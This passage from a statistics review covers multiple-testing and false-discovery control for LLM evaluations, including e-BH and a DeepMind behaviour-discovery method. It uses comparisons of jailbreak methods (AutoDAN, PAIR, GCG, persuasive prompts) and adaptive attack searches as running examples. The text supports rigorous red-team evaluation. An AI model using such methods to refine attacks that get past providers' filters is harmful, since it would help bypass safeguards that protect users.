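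Benjamini–Hochberg is less sensitive than Bonferroni to the size of the family, but padding the family with comparisons that are sure to be significant, such as strong methods against a hopeless one, raises the p-value cutoffs for all the others. This effect unintentionally helped Translation on Vicuna.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that when analysts choose the metric, cutoff or subset after looking at the data, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number reported. For example, Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. If they had looked at all three judges' results and published only the set with the most striking differences, a correction for eight tests would have been too weak. The guide recommends committing to the analysis in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

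### Intervals for the claims that survive

If a team reports intervals only for its significant differences, it has selected differences that are partly due to chance, so ordinary 95% intervals will miss the true values more than 5% of the time. The team can avoid this with simultaneous intervals, which give each of the m differences an interval at level 1 − 0.05/m. All m intervals then contain their true values with probability at least 95%, and this guarantee holds whichever ones the team reports. For eight comparisons, each interval is at the 99.4% level and is about 40% wider than usual.

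If the team can accept that some of the selected intervals will not contain the true difference, it can control the false coverage rate, which is the average share of reported intervals that fail in this way. After Benjamini–Hochberg selects k of m differences, each selected difference gets an interval at level 1 − kq/m. On Vicuna it selected four of eight, so with q = 0.05 the level is 97.5%. The ordinary interval for AutoDAN's lead over the baseline is about 22 to 58 points, and the adjusted interval is about 20 to 60. The procedure requires assumptions about dependence similar to those for Benjamini–Hochberg.

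Arawjo also compared methods for simultaneous intervals and recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m) and is almost identical to Bonferroni. Max-T intervals did badly on small yes/no data sets. With 15 questions, the max-T intervals all contained their true values in only 78% of simulations.

### Intervals for ranks

Readers often care more about a method's rank than its success rate, and ranks are uncertain too. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) derives rank intervals from Tukey's test, and *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) uses the same idea for preference data. The analyst computes simultaneous intervals for all pairwise differences, then uses them to bound each method's rank. For example, if eight methods are compared and two are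 clearly better than method T while one is clearly worse, T's rank interval runs from third to seventh.

The 15 Bonferroni claims on Vicuna place persuasive prompts first and translation eighth. AutoDAN and rewriting could each rank anywhere from second to sixth, DeepInception from fourth to seventh, and in-context examples, PAIR and GCG from second to seventh. With Fisher's exact test, all six middle methods could rank anywhere from second to seventh. Fifty requests are enough to identify the top and bottom methods in this table, but they leave the order in between almost entirely unresolved.

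If only one method's rank matters, the analyst needs only that method's comparisons and gets a narrower interval. *csranks* (2024), the documentation of a software package, illustrates this with countries' scores on an international maths test. The United Kingdom's observed rank was 13th, and the 95% interval for its rank alone ran from 7th to 23rd. The package also computes joint intervals for all countries, which are narrow at the top and bottom of the list and very wide in the middle.

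### The case against correcting

Correction reduces power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a Bonferroni correction over 40 tests multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11. For 28 pairs the factor is 2.0. A paired study with 230 requests and 30% disagreement has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point lead in a single planned test, but only a 37% chance after correction for 28 pairs. The required number of requests grows slowly as more tests are added, and 100 tests need only 2.4 times as many as one.

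Missing a real difference can also do harm, because a safety team that overlooks a strong attack may release a vulnerable model. That can be worse than wasting a week on a weak attack. A non-significant result after correction therefore doesn't justify treating methods as equal. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement among annotators, handles this well by drawing a conclusion from a test only if the test had at least 80% power at Holm's limit, and otherwise reporting the estimate and its interval.

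The other complaint is that the family is arbitrary. T's lead over C is the same whether or not the paper also tests six other methods, yet the correction can make it insignificant. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, offer an alternative. They would estimate all the methods together in a multilevel model, which pulls the estimates towards one another and leaves the intervals unwidened. In the simplest version, method i's observed rate $y_i$ becomes

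$$\hat\theta_i=\bar y+B\,(y_i-\bar y),\qquad B=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where ȳ is the average over methods, τ is the spread of the true rates and σ is the standard error of each observed rate.

Under this model, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods excludes zero when the observed difference exceeds a threshold of $1.96/\sqrt B$ standard errors. If the true rates are spread three times as widely as the errors, the threshold is 2.07, barely stricter than the 1.96 of an uncorrected test. If the two spreads are equal, it is 2.77. If the true rates are spread half as widely as the errors, it is 4.38, much stricter than Bonferroni's 3.12 for eight methods. The threshold depends on how much the methods seem to differ overall, not on how many pairs the analyst tests.

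This answers the complaint about arbitrary families fairly well, but it has limitations. The model must estimate τ from the methods themselves, and eight methods give only a rough estimate. It also assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution. On Vicuna, the observed rates have a standard deviation of 28 points and standard errors of about 7, so the limit would be 2.02. Much of that spread comes from persuasive prompts at 100% and translation at 6%, which would reduce the protection for the six methods in between. The model also does not guarantee control of the FWER or the FDR.

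The pooling must also apply to the groups being compared. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites the multilevel argument to justify leaving out any correction, but its models had random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. The participant effects pull participants towards the average participant, but the compared groups are not pulled towards one another unless they have random effects too. The same mistake is easy to make with jailbreak data. A model with random effects for requests and a fixed effect for each method handles the pairing, but its comparisons between methods still need correcting. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) pools the algorithms themselves and still calls the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons "unclear".

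### What recent evaluations do

Evaluations from 2026 vary widely in how they treat multiple tests. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, lists its families of tests and the number in each, then applies the Holm correction. *Breaking the Assumptions* makes no adjustment across the 30 cells of its main single-turn table. The paper discloses this and calls its bold type for above-baseline cells descriptive. Even so, testing each cell would produce one or two false positives on average if no cell truly differed from the baseline, and the bold type encourages readers to treat every marked cell as a finding.

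Mandujano Reyes shows that a correction can change which differences are significant in a close ranking. Six language models of similar size answered the same 1,497 exam questions and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was no longer significant under a slightly different but equally defensible statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

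The largest drop in significant results after correction is in Gong and Wen (2026), *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They had a language model score prompts on 12 features, then tested whether an increase in each feature was associated with gains or losses on five types of task. Eleven of the 60 tests were significant without correction, where about three would be expected by chance alone. Two, both concerning sequential reasoning, remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 60. The paper presents those two as confirmed and the rest as exploratory, which is a sensible way to keep leads without overstating them. However, the first finding in the abstract is a pattern in mathematical and multi-hop questions that this analysis had classed as exploratory.

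## Can false discoveries be controlled when comparisons are chosen as the data arrive?

An automated search for stronger attacks chooses which methods to compare as it runs. It proposes a variant, tries it on some requests, drops it if it looks weak, and uses the results to propose another. When the budget runs out, the search may have tested 12 variants or 60, some on 20 requests and some on 200. The team then wants to report which variants beat the baseline while limiting the share of those claims that are false.

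Benjamini–Hochberg can't directly limit the false discovery rate (FDR) here. It needs a known number of valid p-values, and an ordinary p-value stops being valid if the search ended a test because the results looked good. P-values that allow for repeated looks stay valid, but the search may still give one candidate more requests because another did badly. This makes the p-values dependent in a way that the usual proofs don't cover. According to *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021), a team that wants an FDR below q then has to run Benjamini–Hochberg at about q/ln(16/q), which is about 2% for a target of 10%.

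### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid this drawback by using e-values, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Their e-BH procedure closely resembles Benjamini–Hochberg. With m tests and a target of q, it works as follows.

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq).
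3. Claim the k differences with the largest e-values.

Suppose eight tests end with the e-values below, and the target is 10%.

| Rank | E-value | Limit if 8 tests were planned | Limit if 16 were planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 160 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 45 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |

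If the team planned eight tests, it can make four claims, because the fourth e-value just meets its limit. If it planned sixteen but ran only eight, the unused tests count as e-values of zero, every limit doubles, and it can make only two claims.

The proof is short. If the rule makes R claims, every claimed e-value E is at least m/(Rq), so 1/R is at most qE/m. Each false claim adds 1/R to the share of claims that are false, and therefore adds at most qE/m. With V false claims and $m_0$ true nulls,

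$$\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\le\frac{q}{m}\sum_{\text{true nulls}}E_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{FDR}\le\frac{m_0}{m}\,q\le q.$$

The last step requires only that each null e-value average at most 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related, so the candidates' e-values can depend on one another in any way. This suits jailbreak comparisons, where all the candidates are compared with the same baseline and often tested on the same requests.

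Early stopping doesn't invalidate the proof either, because a stopped e-process is still an e-value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) confirms that e-BH applied to stopped e-processes controls the FDR even when the data determine the stopping time. The team has to use the value of each e-process when testing stops, not the highest value it reached, because the average of those peaks can exceed 1.

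If E is an e-value, 1/E is a valid p-value, and Benjamini–Hochberg on those p-values makes the same claims as e-BH. But someone who didn't know the p-values came from e-values would need the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to control the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. In the eight-test example, that correction would leave one claim instead of four.

Wang and Ramdas also show how to handle a list that someone has edited after seeing the results. Suppose the team drops the candidate with an e-value of 90 because it is nearly a copy of the leader. It can rerun e-BH on the other seven, as long as it keeps m at 8. The candidates at 400 and 45 pass, but the one at 20 now ranks third and falls short of the 26.7 it needs. With ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, this editing is valid only under extra conditions on the dependence and on how the team chose what to drop.

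The main drawback of e-BH is low power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's actual FDR is often far below the target, so the method misses differences it could safely have claimed. If the team knows the distribution of an e-value under the null, it can recover some power by multiplying the e-value by a boosting factor before applying the rule. Wang and Ramdas put typical factors between 1.3 and 10 in simplified settings.

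### The price of converting p-values

Many tests produce only a p-value. A team can convert it to an e-value with

$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes beforehand. A p-value from a true null is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (or tends to be larger), and the area under this curve from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so E averages at most 1.

Converting a p-value to an e-value loses a lot of evidence. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 0.5/√0.01, or only 5. A single planned test at the 5% level requires an e-value of 20, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0006. Lowering κ to 0.2 makes the bet more aggressive. The e-value for p = 0.01 rises to 8, but the e-value for an unremarkable p = 0.5 falls from 0.71 to 0.35.

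When the data allow it, building the e-value directly is much better than converting a p-value. For the earlier 12-to-2 split, direct betting gave an e-value of about 32, while converting the one-sided McNemar p-value of 0.0065 gives 6 with κ = 0.5 and 11 with κ = 0.2. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg if converting p-values is the only way to get e-values.

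### Deciding on each candidate as it arrives

Online FDR control addresses the related problem in which hypotheses arrive one at a time, possibly without end, and the analyst must decide on each before seeing the next. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced LOND and LORD, the first procedures with a proven FDR limit in this setting. They grew out of alpha-investing, an earlier idea in which the analyst starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some with each discovery.

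Under LORD, the p-value threshold therefore rises after a discovery and falls during a long run of failures. *SAFFRON* (2018) also estimates how much of the budget has been used on true nulls. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that SAFFRON does not use up any budget on tests with promising p-values, which helps when many of the effects are real and strong. The original FDR proofs for LORD and SAFFRON required independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) relaxed this to allow positive, local dependence, but comparing every candidate with the same baseline makes all the tests dependent, not just nearby ones.

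The e-value version, e-LOND, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), works under any dependence. The analyst first divides the error budget into shares $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ that add up to at most 1. If there have been R claims so far, the procedure claims hypothesis t when

$$E_t\ge\frac{1}{q\,\gamma_t\,(R+1)}.$$

With eight equal shares and q = 10%, the limit is 80 before any claim, 40 after one, 26.7 after two and 20 after three. If the eight e-values from the table arrive from largest to smallest, e-LOND makes the same four claims as e-BH. If they arrive from smallest to largest, e-LOND makes only two claims, because the e-values of 20 and 45 both fall below the limit of 80.

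Testing an endless stream of hypotheses requires even stronger evidence, because the shares have to shrink. With shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, the eighth candidate would need an e-value of 720 if there were no earlier claims. A team that can wait until its search ends has little reason to decide on each candidate immediately.

### Bandits with a hypothesis on every arm

The bandit version attaches a null hypothesis to each candidate on a list, such as "this variant is no better than the baseline". After every result, the team chooses which candidate to test next. The aim is to find all the candidates that beat the baseline, rather than only the best one as in best-arm identification, so the procedure can stop testing a strong candidate once there is enough evidence that it beats the baseline.

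*A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (2018) proved that choosing comparisons as the data arrive can take fewer samples than testing every candidate equally often, mainly because big differences need few samples to confirm. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* showed that applying e-BH to an e-process for each candidate keeps the FDR guarantee valid however the team chooses what to sample, so a poor choice wastes queries but doesn't produce extra false claims.

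*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, similar to Thompson sampling, for choosing which candidate to test next. For each candidate not yet declared a discovery, the rule divides the logarithm of the e-value by the number of samples to measure how fast the evidence has grown. It then draws a random value around that rate and tests the candidate with the highest draw. In their simulations, this rule needed far fewer samples than uniform testing to find the same share of real effects.

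They also prove that a procedure never has to withdraw a claim if it collects new data only on candidates it hasn't yet claimed. The e-values of claimed candidates don't change, and an increase in another candidate's e-value can only make the limits easier to meet. A team can therefore act on a claim while the search continues.

### When the results decide how many tests there are

Lin and colleagues assume a fixed list of candidates, but an automated search generates new ones as it goes. The proof of e-BH fails if the team sets m to the number of tests it happened to run.

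Suppose no candidate is better than the baseline, and the search stops at its first success. It tests the first candidate with a bet that gives an e-value of 10 with probability 1/10 and zero otherwise. If that fails, it tests a second with a bet that gives 20 with probability 1/20, then a third with a bet that gives 30 with probability 1/30, and so on up to ten candidates. Every e-value averages 1. But a win on the third candidate gives an e-value of 30, which is exactly the threshold for making one claim after three tests at q = 10%. A win at any other step also exactly meets its threshold, so every win produces a false claim. The chance of a false claim is therefore 26%, although the target was 10%.

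The proof treats the number of tests, m, as a constant and takes it outside the average. That step is no longer valid, because m is small exactly when a null e-value is large.

The simple solution is to fix a maximum number of tests, M, before the search begins and use M in the limits however many tests take place. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a bandit search with this rule BUW-EBH. Its weakness appears in the table above, where the team lost two of the four claims by planning for twice as many tests as it needed.

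### How DISCO works

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed DISCO, a procedure that uses the observed number of tests. DISCO uses a language model to search for patterns in the behaviour of the model being tested. A typical null hypothesis is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

1. The selector, a language model, picks a hypothesis. This can be a new one or one it has already tested. Before the first test of a hypothesis, another model call fixes the statistical test and the null value.
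2. A separate call, which hasn't seen any of the target's responses, writes a batch of new queries. The target model answers them.
3. The test produces a p-value from the answers. DISCO converts it to an e-value with the formula above and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
4. DISCO freezes the hypothesis if the running e-value has reached a ceiling, $e_{\max}$, or if the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches. The selector can't choose a frozen hypothesis again.
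5. The selector learns which of a few broad bins the running e-value is in, but neither the exact value nor the target's answers.
6. When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to all the hypotheses it tested, with m equal to their actual number and an adjusted target level.

In the main experiments, the ceiling was 50 and each hypothesis could have up to three batches. The search also dropped any hypothesis whose running e-value fell below 0.99. With κ = 0.5, a hypothesis with p = 0.01 in every batch has a running e-value of 5, then 25, then 125, which passes the ceiling in the third batch. A hypothesis with p = 0.6 in its first batch has an e-value of 0.65 and is dropped. At this κ, the first batch removes about three-quarters of the hypotheses for which the null is exactly true.

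The bins make the observed m usable. The selector decides how many hypotheses to test, and its only information about a hypothesis's results is that hypothesis's bin history. Given that history, the exact e-value of a true null is independent of m, so the averaging step in the proof is valid again.

### The two bounds

Let P be the probability that a true null reaches the ceiling within the allowed batches. Let A(n) be the average running e-value of a true null after n batches, given that it has stayed below the ceiling, and let A be the largest of these averages. With two bins (below the ceiling and above it), the bound that holds before the search starts is

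$$\mathrm{FDR}\le qA+MP.$$

The first term covers runs in which every true null stays below the ceiling. A can't exceed 1 here, because all the null e-values average at most 1 and leaving out the largest can only lower the average. The second term covers runs in which some true null reaches the ceiling, treating every claim in those runs as false. M remains in the bound but no longer appears in the e-BH limits.

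Madras and colleagues calculate the bound for several settings, with q = 5% and at most 30 hypotheses.

| κ | Ceiling | Bins | P | A | FDR bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 2 | 0.00006 | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 0.00056 | 5.3 | 28% |

A tighter calculation that accounts for the total query budget lowers the 12% to 6.8%. The 28% is higher because the selector receives more information. With three bins, A has to cover a null that the selector can place in the upper part of the range below the ceiling, and such nulls have a much higher average. DISCO would have to run e-BH at 0.7% to bring the bound down to 5%.

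The other bound uses the outcome of a particular run. Suppose DISCO tested m hypotheses, and hypothesis h had $n_h$ batches. Define

$$\epsilon=\frac1m\sum_{h\text{ below the ceiling}}A(n_h),\qquad \delta=mP.$$

With probability at least 1 minus the average of δ, no true null reaches the ceiling. If none does, the expected share of false claims, given the run's batch counts and bins, is at most qε. DISCO can therefore run e-BH at q/ε. For example, if there are two bins and 6 of 12 hypotheses pass the ceiling, ε is at most 0.5, so DISCO can run e-BH at 20% or more for a 10% target.

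Both bounds require the experimenter to fix the ceiling, the batch limit and the bins in advance, and to show the selector only the bins. The p-values of true nulls must follow a known distribution, and each answer must depend only on its own query. If the distribution is unknown but the p-values are valid, a cruder bound of q + M/$e_{\max}$ still holds with two bins. With 30 hypotheses and a ceiling of 50, the extra term adds 60 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. A ceiling of 3,000 would reduce it to one point, but the bins would then give the selector almost no information until a hypothesis had overwhelming evidence.

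DISCO also has a version with unlimited bins, in which the selector may see the exact e-values and the target's answers. This version relies on the run-specific bound, with each hypothesis's own e-value in place of A(n). A single hypothesis that finishes just below the ceiling can make this bound much looser. If one of ten hypotheses ends with an e-value of 45, ε is at least 4.5, and a 10% target requires running e-BH at about 2%.

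### The experiments

Madras and colleagues tested five tasks. The searches looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, topics on which it avoids hedging words, prompts that make an image model draw cats of a particular colour, activities it shows people doing right-handed, and patterns it can or can't mirror correctly. Budgets ranged from 400 to 900 queries.

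Nobody has a complete list of true behaviours for these models, so the researchers checked each claim by trying to replicate it with 100 new queries. They counted a claim as verified if the new p-value was at most 0.05. For their main FDR estimate, they doubled the share of claims whose new p-value exceeded 0.5, because a false claim exceeds 0.5 about half the time and a true one rarely does.

When a language model investigated the target and reported what it believed it had found, without correction, the estimated FDRs were high. They were roughly 0.4 to 0.95 according to the paper's summary, but ranged from 0.08 to 1 on individual tasks. One approach asked the target model to describe its own behaviour. On the text tasks, this approach made an average of 7.5 claims per run, of which only about one was verified.

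With e-BH, half the budget went to the search and half to testing its proposals with new queries. The average FDR fell to around the 10% target, and verified discoveries fell by 36%. Some combinations still exceeded the target, including the self-description approach on the handedness task, which had an estimated FDR of 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test consistently, which no correction can fix.

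The table shows the average number of verified discoveries per run for the bandit searches at a 10% target.

| Procedure | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| BUW-EBH (fixed maximum) | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Claim anything with an e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO made about 60% to 70% more discoveries than BUW-EBH, with an estimated false discovery rate of about 1% or less for both. On the mirroring task, the two were almost equal, with 1.05 discoveries for DISCO and 1.00 for BUW-EBH. In the text tasks, the gain came mostly from the three-bin version, which averaged 8.9 verified discoveries, compared with 5.3 for the unlimited version.

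The rule in the last row controls the error of each test separately and makes no allowance for the number of tests, yet its estimated FDR was also about 1%, which weakens the case for correction. Most hypotheses that gathered strong evidence in these searches were evidently true. In a simulation where true patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded its FDR target, while DISCO and BUW-EBH stayed below theirs. Testing variants of an attack on a well-defended model is probably more like the simulation, since most changes to a prompt won't make it better than a strong baseline.

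The guarantee in the main experiments was also slightly weaker than 10%. The average δ was 0.041 for text and 0.023 for images, so the limits on the overall FDR were about 14% and 12%, respectively. The measured rates were far below these limits. However, the same models ran the search and the replication, so a consistent mistake in labelling the answers could have gone undetected in both.

### A null hypothesis for jailbreak methods

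None of these tasks compares jailbreak methods. Madras and colleagues distinguish their problem from jailbreaking, which they describe as a search for individual failures or for aggregate figures such as ASR. But "variant j beats the baseline" is a pattern in their sense, because it is a claim about a population of requests.

Once the team has specified the estimand and the baseline C, the null hypothesis for variant j is

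$$H_j:\ \alpha_j-\alpha_C\le d,$$

where d is the smallest lead that matters, or zero. For each new request drawn at random, let D be the paired difference between the variant and the baseline (1, 0 or −1). The team multiplies the variant's running e-value by

$$1+\lambda(D-d),$$

with λ between 0 and 1/(1 + d). If the null is true, D averages at most d, so the factor averages at most 1. With d = 0 and λ = 0.5, this is the same bet as before. With d = 5 points, the 12-to-2 split over 100 requests gives only 2.7 instead of 32, because each of the 86 ties now counts slightly against the variant.

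e-BH still controls the false discovery rate when candidates share requests, because it allows any dependence between their e-values. But each candidate needs requests that the search hasn't used, because a success on a request that shaped the prompt is no longer a fair bet and makes the e-value invalid.

If the claim concerns only a fixed set of 100 requests, the team can more easily draw requests from the set at random with replacement and collect new responses from both methods each time. The average of D is then the variant's true lead on that set, whatever data the search has already used, so the bet remains fair and the team can keep sampling for as long as it likes.

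### What an adaptive attacker would break

An adaptive attack program learns by reading the target's responses. This breaks the guarantee of three-bin DISCO, which requires that the selector see only the bins. Hiding the responses would restore the guarantee but would also remove much of what makes such a program effective. BUW-EBH and the unlimited version of DISCO both allow the selector to read the responses.

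The program may also revise a variant partway through its test. The accumulated e-value applies only to the old prompt, so the revised version has to start again at 1 and count as a new test. Madras and colleagues leave hypotheses that change during testing, and the reuse of data, as open problems. A method that carries lessons from one request to the next creates the same difficulty here as it does in a race.

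The target can also change during the search, since a provider may block an account after many harmful requests or update its filters. Responses then depend on earlier queries, contrary to DISCO's assumption. Running the variant and the baseline on each request at nearly the same time protects the comparison from changes that affect both equally, but not from a filter that has learned to recognise one of them.

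Assuming that the distribution of null p-values is known is a problem even without an adaptive attacker. Randomising a p-value can make its distribution exactly uniform when the variant and the baseline are equally good. But many variants will be worse than the baseline, and their p-values tend to be larger by an unknown amount. Only the cruder M/$e_{\max}$ bound clearly covers these variants.

A simpler design avoids most of these problems. The search can use any information to propose any variant, but it freezes each variant, then tests it on new requests with the direct bet above, and applies e-BH with a maximum number of comparisons, M, set in advance. Suppose a variant leads by 10 percentage points and the methods disagree on 14% of requests. With a false discovery rate target of 10% and M = 30, a single claimed discovery needs an e-value of 300, which takes roughly 165 requests on average.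 With M = 300, it takes about 230.

Setting M twice as high as necessary adds only about 20 requests per strong variant, because e-values grow exponentially with the amount of data. A procedure that allows each hypothesis only three batches, like DISCO, can't offset a stricter limit by collecting more data, so the observed number of tests matters more for such a procedure.

The judge remains a weak point in any of these designs. Suppose a variant is no better than the baseline but wins 55% of the disagreements because the judge is slightly lenient with its responses. Each disagreement then multiplies the e-value by 1.05 on average instead of 1. Wang and Ramdas show that if null e-values average 1 + ε instead of 1, the FDR limit rises only by a factor of 1 + ε. But the error compounds in a running e-value. After 50 disagreements its average is about 11, which raises a 10% limit above 100%.
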